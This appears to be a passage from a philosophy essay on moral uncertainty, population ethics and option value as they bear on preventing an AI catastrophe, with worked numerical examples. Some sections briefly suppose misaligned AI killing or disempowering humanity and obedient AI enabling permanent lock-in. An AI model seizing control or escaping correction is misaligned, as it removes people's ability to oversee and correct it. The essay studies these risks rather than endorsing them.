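The expected choiceworthiness of prevention is 60 + 1.5 − 0.1*X*, or 61.5 − 0.1*X*. For the health programme, it is 0.6 + 3 + 1, or 4.6. Prevention therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness as long as *X* is below 569.

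Two of the three theories favour the health programme, despite the seemingly comfortable margin. On the person-affecting view, prevention is good because it protects people alive today, but the same money does twice as much good in the health programme. Theories can therefore agree that prevention is good but disagree about whether it should take priority. Even if we replaced −*X* with +5, making prevention good on all three theories, two would still favour the health programme and neither option would dominate.

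### Favourite theories, votes and parliaments

Some philosophers reject this kind of weighing. Under the rule known as My Favourite Theory, a person should follow the theory she finds most likely. The donor finds the total view most likely, so she should pay for prevention. Under this rule, she should do so however large *X* is, and even if prevention were a grave wrong on every other theory.

MacAskill and his co-authors object that the rule depends on how we divide up theories. Suppose the donor realises that her 0.6 credence in the total view is split equally among three versions, which differ slightly in how they count minds that run on computers. Each version gets 0.2, so her favourite theory is now the person-affecting view, at 0.3, and the rule implies that she should pay for the health programme, even though only the labels have changed.

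She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be best. Prevention has a 0.6 chance of being best whether she counts one total view or three. But this rule still ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice between two options. Option A is slightly wrong on a theory with 51% credence and permissible on a theory with 49% credence. Option B is permissible on the first theory but gravely wrong on the second. Option B is more likely to be permissible, but choosing it seems reckless because it has a 49% chance of being gravely wrong.

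Voting has similar problems. Prevention wins by 60 to 40 if each theory gets votes in proportion to the donor's credence in it, but the health programme wins by two to one if each theory gets one vote. The phrase "nearly every theory" suggests counting each theory once, but the number of theories depends on how finely we divide them.

Another proposal is an imaginary moral parliament. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes it as a body in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the delegates debate and bargain over what to do. Under simple majority voting, the donor's 60 total-view delegates would always win. With bargaining, the 10 suffering-focused delegates might accept prevention if the work also made the worst futures less likely, and the 30 person-affecting delegates might ask for part of the budget to go to health.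 Near-agreement helps because a measure that many delegates want and few strongly oppose needs few concessions to pass. But the result depends on the bargaining rules, so the proposal doesn't give a single answer to the donor's choice.

### Why large numbers favour the total view

The donor in the example thinks the total view is more likely than not to be true. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that someone with very little credence in the total view may still end up following it. They apply the expected-value rule to axiologies, so their result is about which outcomes are better and leaves out rights and duties.

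In their main example, a society can choose a risky policy that makes present people slightly better off but adds to the chance of extinction. Let *N* be the number of future people if humanity survives, *w* their average wellbeing, and *e* the added chance of extinction. On the total view, the risky policy has an expected cost of *eNw* and a fixed benefit, *b*, to present people. On the rival theories that favour the policy, its advantage never exceeds some fixed amount, *B*, however many future people there might be. If *q* is the person's credence in the total view, the safe policy has the higher expected value whenever

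*q*(*eNw* − *b*) > (1 − *q*)*B*.

The left side grows with *N* and the right side doesn't, so for any credence *q* above zero, the safe policy is better if the number of future people is large enough. A smaller *q* requires a larger *N*. Greaves and Ord prove this for rivals that include the average view and two person-affecting views, assuming that the way we compare the theories' scales doesn't change with *N*.

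They also ask whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that people alive today can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 if each gives up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. The expected gain is 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. After subtracting the sacrifice from the gain, the total view favours acting 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it. Someone who thinks the total view is only one-fiftieth as likely as the person-affecting view should therefore still make the sacrifice.

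### Outweighing is different from robustness

This result supports the robustness argument less than it can seem to, because it comes from one theory outweighing the others. The safe policy can win even if most of the theories a person takes seriously count against it.

We can tell the two apart by removing a theory and doing the sum again. A robust conclusion would stay the same whichever theory we removed. Without the total view, the donor's remaining credences become 0.75 in the person-affecting view and 0.25 in the suffering-focused view. Prevention then scores 3.75 − 0.25*X* and the health programme scores 10, so the health programme is better even if *X* is zero.

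Greaves and Ord give an example of more genuine agreement. Living standards have risen over the centuries, so the average view may also favour human survival, independently of the total view.

Large numbers don't always favour survival, either. Greaves and Ord point out that critical-level views, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold, also have stakes that grow without limit. Someone with credence in several such views should reason as if she held a single view whose threshold is their average, weighted by credence. The total view is a critical-level view with a threshold of zero, so 40% credence in it and 10% in a view with a threshold of 10 is equivalent to 50% credence in a view with a threshold of 2.

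In Hanson's economy of short-lived emulated minds, each mind has a lifetime welfare of 1. For this person, each new mind has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − 10), or −0.5. Although she finds the total view four times as likely as its rival, a billion such minds would lower the future's expected value by half a billion units, and her reason not to bring that future about grows with the number of minds.

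A suffering-focused view could have the same effect. Greaves and Ord say that a theory avoids being outweighed only if its preference for the risky policy grows without bound as the future population grows, and they doubt that any serious axiology meets this condition. But a view that adds up suffering without limit does meet it, if a larger population means more suffering. Suppose each future life is worth *a* on the total view and −*s* on the suffering-focused view. With the donor's credences of 0.6 and 0.1 in these views, *N* lives contribute *N*(0.6*a* − 0.1*s*) to the expected value. If *s* is more than six times *a*, the suffering-focused view outweighs the total view, however large *N* is. If the donor found the two views equally likely, *s* would only have to be larger than *a*.

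Greaves and Ord accept that it is sometimes unreasonable to let an unlikely theory decide what to do. A minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun shouldn't govern anyone's behaviour, however high the supposed stakes. They compare such cases to Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. They think reducing extinction risk is more like insuring a house, because an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and its relatives at least 1% credence. That seems right about the total view, but it won't reassure people who think expected value is the wrong rule. Greaves and Ord say that it would not be unreasonable to reject the rule because of their result.

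Baker is more critical, arguing that proponents of expected choiceworthiness have found no satisfactory way to stop very unlikely theories with enormous stakes from dominating the calculation. Infinite stakes are a worse problem, because an option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined if a person gives some credence to a theory on which the option is infinitely good and some to a theory on which it is infinitely bad.

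### Comparing the scales of different theories

The donor's table assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on another. If we multiplied the person-affecting row by 39, that theory's ranking of the two options would stay the same, but the health programme would beat prevention overall even with *X* at zero. The verdict therefore depends on a conversion rate that the theories may not provide.

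One way to set the rate is to find something on which two theories agree. In their calculation of extinction risk, Greaves and Ord assume that a given benefit to someone already alive is equally valuable on the total view and the person-affecting view, so the two views differ only about whether future people count as well. This is a natural choice for these two theories. It also gives the total view far higher stakes, because that view adds the value of future people to the value both views assign to present people.

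There can be more than one natural way to compare the stakes of two theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who thinks human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare but gives some credence to the view that they matter equally. She might suppose that on the equal view animals matter far more than she had thought, or that humans matter far less. The equal view has high stakes on the first comparison and low stakes on the second. The donor could likewise suppose that each present person matters less on the total view than on the person-affecting view, which would make the total view less able to outweigh its rivals.

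Another approach rescales every theory's scores for the options to the same overall spread. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every theory. Variance normalisation equalises the variance, which measures how far a theory's scores spread around their average. Both are meant to give equally credible theories equal influence.

Suppose *X* is 100 and the donor has a third option, doing nothing, which scores zero on every theory. The table compares the donor's original credences with those of a second donor, who gives 0.3 to the total view, 0.6 to the person-affecting view and 0.1 to the suffering-focused view.

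| Rule | Original donor | Second donor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, original scales | Prevention | Prevention |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal ranges | Prevention | Health programme |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variances | Prevention | Health programme |
| Favourite theory | Prevention | Health programme |
| Option most likely to be best | Prevention | Health programme |

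All five rules favour prevention for the donor who thinks the total view is more likely than not to be true. For the second donor, prevention wins only on the original scales, where the total view's high stakes make up for the donor's low credence in it. Greaves and Ord likewise find that one theory can still outweigh the others under some forms of normalisation, though much less easily.

Normalisation has a serious drawback, however. Baker imagines someone divided equally between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* whose main teaching is to take it easy. Intuitively, she should give much more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, because far more is at stake if Singer is right. Normalisation instead gives the two views equal weight. Anyone who uses it to stop the total view from dominating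 the decision must also accept results like this one.

### Why moral uncertainty offers few easy lessons

The robustness argument belongs to a family of arguments that try to reach practical conclusions without settling which moral theory is true. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argues that philosophers have drawn such conclusions too simply. His objections concern the comparison of scales and what he calls interaction effects, which arise because moral uncertainty affects many questions at once.

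The book he wrote with Bykvist and Ord illustrates this with vegetarianism again. Avoiding meat may carry moral risk after all. Buying beef or lamb leads farmers to raise more animals, some of which may have fairly good lives, so on the total view it could be wrong not to buy the meat. A strict diet may also use up money that could help the poor. The book's 2016 figure for doing as much good as saving a life is about $3,200, and an extra $1.53 a week adds up to roughly that much over forty years.

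Moral uncertainty also strengthens the case for causes that compete with preventing an AI catastrophe. The book argues that it should lead people to give relieving suffering more weight than a classical utilitarian would, because some reasonable views hold that relieving suffering matters more than promoting happiness and none hold that it matters less. It also finds a strong case for giving to the world's poor, since failing to give might be as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you. These arguments have the same form as the robustness argument but support the health programme, so the donor can't count moral uncertainty only in favour of prevention.

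*Existential risk as common cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. There can be no art if everyone is dead, so this person has a reason to reduce existential risk, and so do people who care most about knowledge, friendship or justice. The post's author once thought the argument was stronger for people who were unsure which of these things is good in itself. He now thinks that this doesn't follow, and that the argument covers different goals within consequentialism but not different kinds of moral theory. For instance, someone who believes in honouring a value in her own conduct may feel no duty to ensure that there is more of it in the future.

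The arithmetic of expected choiceworthiness supports the retraction. Credences add up to 1, so the rule averages the theories' scores instead of adding them together. If prevention scores 50 for the lover of art and 50 for the lover of knowledge, it also scores 50 for someone divided between them. Uncertainty weakens the case for someone who begins certain of the total view. In the donor's example, prevention's score falls from 100 to 61.5 − 0.1*X*. Uncertainty strengthens the case only for people who begin with a theory that favours something else. Someone certain of the person-affecting view should choose the health programme, but she should switch to prevention if she moved just 5% of her credence to the total view.

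A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument also works in reverse. Extinction would end everything bad as well as everything good, so someone who cares most about preventing pain or racism could use the same reasoning to favour extinction. The author replied that few people value such aims above all else. The commenter thought there was even wider agreement that suffering, cruelty and injustice are bad, which left the two arguments to be weighed against each other.

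## The argument from keeping humanity's options open

Rules such as expected choiceworthiness and the moral parliament turn a person's present moral views into a choice, but those views may all be badly mistaken. Bostrom uses this possibility to make a second argument for preventing existential catastrophe, one that doesn't need moral theories to agree. We may not know in any detail what would count as a great success for humanity, and the best outcomes may be ones that nobody can yet imagine. He therefore argues that we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it, an ability that an existential catastrophe would destroy.

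The argument appeals to option value, the value of being able to decide later, with better knowledge. The idea comes from finance, and according to *Option value*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental economists use it heavily to value delaying irreversible decisions. A government can put off flooding a valley for a reservoir and still flood it later, but once the valley is flooded, the government can't get it back. Waiting is worth something if the government is unsure which choice is better, expects to learn more, and will still be free to act on what it learns. Extinction looks like the extreme case because it is irreversible, while a surviving humanity could still choose to die out later.

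### What Bostrom's argument requires

Survival alone isn't enough for Bostrom. He wants humanity to reach a state that meets four conditions:

1. People have far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement.
2. They are far better at solving problems of global coordination.
3. They have far greater technological capabilities and physical resources.
4. Their values have not become corrupted on the way there, and have improved if possible.

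Coordination and technology widen the range of things humanity can do. Knowledge helps people foresee where each choice would lead, and uncorrupted values make them more likely to choose well.

More of any one of these is not always better. A technology that arrives before people have the insight and coordination to handle it could be fatal. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or coast through space for a long time, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. Burning just enough to hover would only delay a crash, so the best policy is to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. He thinks humanity should likewise look for a path that is likely to end somewhere safe, even if the path is less stable.

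Bostrom even says that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case it decides after long and careful deliberation that a quick end would be best. He considers that decision fairly unlikely, and adds that the ability might be beneficial only once people were wise enough not to use it by mistake.

### The long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, a condition in which its long-term potential is no longer in danger, and then take its time to work out what kind of future would be best. He calls this second stage the Long Reflection.

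MacAskill had already described the idea in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable before they settle other stars or commit civilisation to any one plan. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is a small share of its future, like someone who lives to eighty spending seven hours deciding what to do with their life.

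MacAskill's main reason is that people who thought hard about ethics have often been confidently wrong. Aristotle, though brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes that are just as deep. During the reflection, people would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as a better understanding of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. If they couldn't resolve some disagreements, they could compromise by devoting part of civilisation to art and flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

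So the argument relies on some agreement among moral theories, but only about the conditions for finding out which theory is right. It also assumes that reflection improves people's moral views. In a master's thesis in philosophy, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Rozendal (2019) doubts that philosophers will resolve their disagreements about population ethics soon, because every known theory in the field has implications that many of them find unacceptable. That is a good reason not to wait for a resolution before making decisions about AI, but it is weaker evidence about what people could learn in 10,000 years. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with that much time would converge. If they didn't, he says, he would become more suspicious of the idea that there is a correct answer.

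### A worked example

Suppose that survival has a 0.6 probability of leading to a good future, worth +100, and a 0.4 probability of leading to a bad future, worth −150. The bad future might contain vast amounts of suffering. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is then 60 − 60 = 0, so it gives us no reason to prefer survival to extinction.

Now suppose that people in the bad future would recognise how bad it was and end it with probability *c*, before it had done much harm. The expected value of survival becomes

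60 − 60(1 − *c*) = 60*c*.

Survival is worth 30 if *c* is 0.5 and 3 if *c* is 0.05, so even a slight chance of correction makes survival the better prospect.

It is enough only because the example starts from exactly zero. If the good and bad futures were equally likely, survival would be worth −25 + 75*c*, which is better than extinction only if *c* is more than one-third. But people might be able to turn a bad future into the good one instead of ending it. Survival in the original example would then be worth 100*c*, or 5 when *c* is 0.05.

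We also have to avoid counting option value twice. As Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a perfect calculation of the future's expected value would already include it. Someone who allowed for later corrections in her probability of 0.4 shouldn't count them again.

### Why the option may be missing where it is needed

Rozendal argues that *c* is low in the futures that matter most. People can correct a bad future only if they are able and willing to change its course. But people who are wise, altruistic and well coordinated enough to give up their own civilisation for moral reasons are unlikely to have built a terrible one. Most of the bad futures that worry us would come from people who are powerful but unwise, or who can't coordinate.

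Rozendal concludes that the option value of preventing extinction is neither clearly positive nor large. There may be a little option value in unusual cases, such as when a small group of altruists could bring about extinction but couldn't improve matters in any other way. But the same power could allow a small group of ambitious people to destroy a future that was going extremely well. If people would wrongly end the good future with probability *e*, survival in the example is worth 60(*c* − *e*), which is negative whenever the wrong decision is more likely than the right one.

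Oswald-Drummond (2023), in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, makes a similar case about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). The inhabitants of the worst futures would probably lack the control or the impartial concern needed to stop. If they had both, it would be hard to explain why their world was so dystopian. Oswald-Drummond does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction, but thinks some resources should go towards improving the future if humanity survives.

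The post quotes a sharper version from Lukas Gloor, who writes about priorities for people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes. He argues that if we concentrate on survival and leave preventing suffering to our descendants, they will do so only if they turn out to be thoughtful altruists willing to change course. In that case, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures.

Rozendal and Oswald-Drummond draw on Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who consider the option of deciding not to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future people would have to do well on values, knowledge, selflessness and coordination all at once to take this option, since a single group that defied the decision could start settling space by itself. They illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of settlement. They give equal chances to two moral views, one focused on preventing bad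 things and a balanced one that also values creating good things, and equal chances to good and indifferent actors being in control.

| Correct moral view | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Focused on preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide against settlement |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

Each combination has a probability of 0.25, so the expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it, a gain of 2.5. Removing the harm of −100 would add 25, but the indifferent actors who cause that harm have no interest in removing it. In a separate model, where the 90% confidence interval for the future's value runs from −0.9 to 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the option value at 0.07. They call it "fairly moderate" and stress how uncertain it is. They conclude that reducing extinction risk is good mostly because of other considerations.

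### How much of the argument survives

The objection is strongest for futures that go wrong through cruelty, indifference or loss of control, and weaker for those that go wrong through honest moral mistakes, because Aristotle's case suggests that a serious and intelligent person can get something terribly wrong. A well-meaning civilisation might cause enormous suffering to beings it didn't realise were conscious, and stop once it found out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value is larger for someone whose doubts about the future come mainly from moral uncertainty, provided she is optimistic about the people who will be in charge.

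Suppose the 0.4 probability of a bad future consists of 0.1 for honest mistakes and 0.3 for bad rulers or hostile machines. Suppose also that the probability of correction is 0.8 for honest mistakes but only 0.02 for bad rulers or hostile machines. Survival is then worth 12.9, of which 12 comes from correcting honest mistakes. The option argument is therefore strong for someone who mainly fears that decent people will get morality wrong, but very weak for someone who mainly fears tyrants.

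In the passage Oswald-Drummond quotes, Gloor also accepts that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Our descendants will know more about the world, and what they learn may change which risks look worst. He doesn't think this makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in views on which it matters greatly how good the future could be. He considers option value highly relevant once that credence is reasonably large.

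One commenter on the post objected to its title because the criticism applies to preventing extinction but not to every way of keeping options open. This seems right, and it suggests working to raise *c*. In the original example, raising *c* from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the value of survival from 3 to 30. Anything that makes a future civilisation better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes would raise *c*.

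Another commenter asked whose options we are preserving. Deferring a decision works best when you are the one who will make it, and humanity as a whole might make choices you would hate, such as endorsing harsh retribution or accepting enormous s-risks for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter imagines AIs that want only to fill the universe with paperclips, and that first hold a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. This is a serious problem for someone who expects to reject humanity's considered judgement, but much less so for someone who would accept that judgement as better than her own.

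### How AI could close options

AI that killed everyone would end humanity's options. A takeover that left people alive would end nearly all of those options, because people would have no power to act on what they learned. The case for preventing extinction by AI is also stronger than in the example if the AIs' own civilisation would be bad. If that civilisation were worth −20, instead of the 0 that the example gives to extinction, human survival would be better by 20 even with *c* at zero. Rozendal similarly treats AI as an exception, because misaligned AI could lead to outcomes much worse than extinction, while aligned AI could lead to much better ones and reduce other risks. Rozendal concludes that alignment is important on practically every ethical theory.

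Successful alignment could also close options. Bostrom imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was dismally flawed. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would put people in a similar position. Their choice could lead to lock-in, an event after which values, institutions or the distribution of power become very hard to change. Rozendal notes that a totalitarian regime able to design new minds might never create any that would rebel. Under such a regime, *c* would be close to zero, even though humans were in control and the AI did exactly what they asked.

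Even people with good intentions could cause lock-in. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill considers a society in which obedient AIs already run the economy and people tell them to work out what is right and then do it. He calls this "quite a reckless thing to do", although he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts to discover. He would prefer the AIs to do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people keep making the judgements. Under this approach, any transfer of decisions to AIs would be gradual and might take a very long time.

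### Which measures keep options open

Shelters and food stores mainly keep people alive. After a nuclear war they might also preserve the chance to rebuild, but they might not protect people from a hostile superintelligence, which could seek out the last survivors. An AI system that guaranteed human survival but left people no say in anything would preserve none of the abilities that Bostrom's argument is about.

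Alignment research keeps options open if it produces systems that people can correct, retrain or switch off. It does much less if it produces systems that carry out one group's present wishes for ever, because only that group gets to choose. The argument therefore also supports safeguards that prevent a government or company from using AI to seize control, even where nobody's life is at risk. It might also support an agreement to delay settling space. Anthony DiGiovanni warns that if settlement begins before people have reflected together, the distances between the resulting civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority.

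A pause in AI development keeps open the decision about whether to build advanced AI for as long as the pause lasts, but its value depends on what people do with the time. If they don't learn more or coordinate better, they are like Bostrom's hovering rocket, which burns fuel without getting any closer to orbit. A permanent ban would close options if it stopped humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

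## How much an AI catastrophe matters if possible future people do not count

Most of the people who would use humanity's options have not been born yet. On the total view, if AI killed everyone, nearly all of the loss would be that these people never exist. Many people find this hard to believe, because someone who never exists does not miss anything. They may prefer a person-affecting view, which Jan Narveson summed up by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (quoted in Thornley, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*). If Narveson is right, the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's calculation give us no reason to prevent extinction, and the case for preventing an AI catastrophe has to rest mainly on the people it would kill.

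### Whose lives still count

Thornley uses the word "extra" for people whose welfare does not count in the usual way, and person-affecting views disagree about who is extra. On presentism, it is everyone who is not yet alive. If AI killed everyone next year, a presentist would count the loss of the remaining years of about 8.2 billion lives. If it killed everyone in 2200, she would count no loss, because everybody alive today would already be dead. Greaves (2016), in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, objects that presentism cannot rank a blissful future above a hellish one if nobody in it is alive yet.

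Necessitarianism counts only the people who will exist whatever we choose. Few future people qualify, because who comes into existence depends on which couples meet and exactly when they conceive, and any major decision about AI would change those details across the world. After a few decades, nearly all new people would exist only because of the choice we had made. Comparativism, which counts the people who exist in both of two outcomes, has the same result here. On either view, the loss that counts is roughly the loss to the present generation.

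On actualism, everyone who ever actually exists counts, so the size of the loss depends on what happens. If AI kills everyone, only the victims count, because later generations never exist. If people prevent the catastrophe, those generations will exist and their happiness counts too. On harm-minimisation views, we should minimise how far people's welfare falls short of what it could have been, and nobody is harmed in an outcome where they don't exist. An AI that killed everyone would therefore harm all its victims, but none of the people who would otherwise have lived later.

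Necessitarianism has trouble with delayed disasters. Suppose our decisions today determine whether AI kills ten billion people in 2150. Those victims would not have existed if we had chosen differently, so their deaths seem not to count. Thornley describes "wide" versions that avoid this by matching people in one outcome with different people in the other. The ten billion who die early would be matched with ten billion who live out their lives, and the difference would count as a loss. But the generations after 2150 would have no counterparts in the outcome where humanity dies out, so their absence would still not count as a loss.

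Thornley isolates the disagreement between person-affecting views and the total view by comparing two futures. In the Short Future, a disaster ends humanity a century from now, too late to kill anyone alive today. In the Good Future, 10<sup>17</sup> people live wonderful lives. On the total view, everyone alive today should accept a life barely worth living for a less than one-in-a-million chance of replacing the Short Future with the Good Future. On nearly all person-affecting views, we don't have to make this sacrifice even if it is certain to work, and on some it would be wrong to make it.

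### What one generation is worth

Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point saves 82 million existing people in expectation (8.2 billion × 0.01). *Our Top Charities*, a list by the charity evaluator GiveWell last updated in September 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life through its four recommended programmes at $3,500 to $5,500. At $5,000 each, saving 82 million people this way would cost $410 billion, so someone who cares only about saving existing lives should be willing to pay up to that amount for each percentage point.

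No health charity could spend that sum and still save a life for every $5,000. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so 82 million deaths is more than 130 years' worth. The comparison works better for a single donation. A million dollars given to a health charity saves about 200 lives, so the same money would have to lower the risk from AI by one in 41 million to save as many lives in expectation. A child who escapes malaria may live another 70 years, while the average victim of an AI catastrophe might lose about 35, so if we count years of life instead, the donation would have to lower the risk by about one in 20 million. The required reduction would double again if the danger were a takeover that killed only half of humanity.

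The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* cites Lewis (2018) for the "person-affecting" argument that we should reduce existential risk for the sake of people who already exist. Its strength depends on how large the risk is, when the catastrophe would happen, and how much of the risk spending can remove. Suppose spending $1 billion in a year removes 1% of that year's risk, and each person who dies loses 35 years of life.

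| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, spread evenly over a century | 8,200 | $122,000 | $3,500 |
| 10%, spread evenly over a century | 82,000 | $12,200 | $350 |
| 10%, spread evenly over twenty years | 410,000 | $2,400 | $70 |

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) takes about $100 per year of life as the benchmark for the best global health work. Only the most alarming estimate in the table gives a lower cost, and even that cost would rise to $700 if the money removed a thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth. On a person-affecting view, then, people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive may also have to disagree about priorities. These figures also leave out anything existing people would lose if safety work delayed useful AI.

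### The case for government spending

Rich governments routinely pay far more than $100 to save a year of life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years, they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

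Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures against all three dangers. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, they assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

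The weakest input is the size of the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley claim that, among the many possible worlds that fit our evidence, the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the claim rests on their judgement. Under their other cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. If the risk this decade were 0.1% instead of 1.85%, and the package removed the same share of it, the benefit would be about $35 billion, less than a tenth of the cost.

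Shulman and Thornley allow only a small part of the spending, up to $10 billion, for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest goes to preventing pandemics. By their cautious method, $10 billion of AI work would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. So someone can doubt that the whole package is worthwhile and still accept the AI part.

A government's cost-benefit test is much easier to pass than a comparison with a malaria charity. If we count lives everywhere, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million people, and the package costs up to $80,000 per life. That is far less than the $7 million at which a government department values a life, but 16 times the $5,000 a donor would pay to save a life from malaria. Even if the package reduced the risk by 0.5 points, it could cost $16,000 per life. So the calculation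 gives the American government a strong reason to act on behalf of its citizens, but it doesn't give an impartial donor a reason to switch from malaria to the package as a whole.

Shulman and Thornley think the modesty of their conclusion is an advantage, because a policy based on the loss of future generations would require sacrifices that citizens of a democracy would refuse to make. The two approaches differ, for instance, on refuges in which a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation. Refuges do little for most people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the long-run future.

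### Whether the asymmetry favours an empty future

Thornley imagines that Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. If the welfare of possible future people never matters, she acts wrongly, which is hard to accept. The procreation asymmetry avoids this verdict by holding that creating a miserable life makes the world worse, while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse.

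But the asymmetry may go too far in the other direction. Mogensen discusses an argument from Nils Holtug, who imagines a generation that can either carry on the human race or have no children. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each miserable life that we add makes the outcome worse.
2. Each happy life that we add makes it neither better nor worse.
3. If humanity survives, the future will contain many happy lives and some miserable ones.
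4. Something bad together with something neutral is bad overall.
5. Therefore, leaving aside the people alive now, an empty future is better than a populated one.

The deaths of people alive now also count in an AI catastrophe, but they might not outweigh the future misery that extinction would prevent. If one in a thousand of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives were miserable, survival would lead to 10<sup>13</sup> miserable lives, or more than 1,200 for each person the catastrophe would kill. The asymmetry would then imply a very large reason to let extinction happen, rather than just a weaker reason to prevent it.

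Mogensen (2021) rejects step 4 in *Do not go gentle*. His argument depends on what it means for adding a happy life to be neutral. Defenders of neutrality usually say that the world with the extra happy person is not better, not worse and not exactly as good as the world without her, so we cannot rank the two. They deny that the worlds are exactly as good because of cases like the following. Suppose that adding someone at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would each leave the world exactly as good as before. The two results would then be equally good, even though the second is better for her and worse for nobody.

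Mogensen then compares three outcomes. In each of them, one existing person has a welfare of 5.

| Outcome | Existing person | New person | Another new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childless | 5 | – | – |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed is plausibly better than Modest, because the same people exist in both and one gains more in Mixed than the other loses. If Childless were better than Mixed, it would therefore also be better than Modest. But Modest only adds two lives worth living to Childless, so neutrality implies that Childless is not better than Modest. Childless is therefore not better than Mixed either, even though Mixed adds a miserable life and the only other life it adds counts as neutral. Since adding something neutral can cancel out something bad, the asymmetry does not imply that an empty future is better.

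The reply is sound, and this version of the asymmetry avoids the conclusion that extinction is good. But it also no longer implies that extinction is bad, because neutral lives can cancel out good things too. Mogensen warns that they could cancel out whatever favours human survival. Suppose an AI catastrophe would leave an existing person with a lifetime welfare of 5, while preventing it would give her 45 and lead to a new person at 10. In a third outcome, she has 5 and the new person has 60. If we rank outcomes with the same people by their total welfare, this outcome is better than prevention, at 65 against 55. Neutrality implies that it is not better than the catastrophe, since it only adds a happy life. Prevention is worse than this third outcome, so it cannot be better than the catastrophe either, even though it saves the existing person's life.

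### Keeping the duty to save the living

Thomas (2019) avoids that result in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* by asking what we ought to choose instead of which outcome is better. In one of his cases, Adam can live alone with welfare of 100, Adam, Eve and Cain can each have 105, or Adam can have 95 while Eve and Cain each have 125. We ought to choose three people at 105 over Adam alone, since this benefits Adam and the new lives are good. We ought to choose the unequal outcome over the equal one, since the same people are better off on average. Yet we may choose Adam alone over the unequal outcome, because he is better off alone and nobody has a duty to create the others.

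These choices form a cycle, which many philosophers regard as a sign of confusion. Thomas thinks that the asymmetry itself strongly suggests such cycles and that they are no strong objection to it. Accepting them lets us say that we ought to save the living, even if many neutral lives follow. Thomas notes that one version of the asymmetry avoids the cycle, but it never requires us to create extra people, however much this would benefit those who already exist. Human survival would almost certainly bring new people into existence, so on that version we would have no duty to prevent an AI catastrophe.

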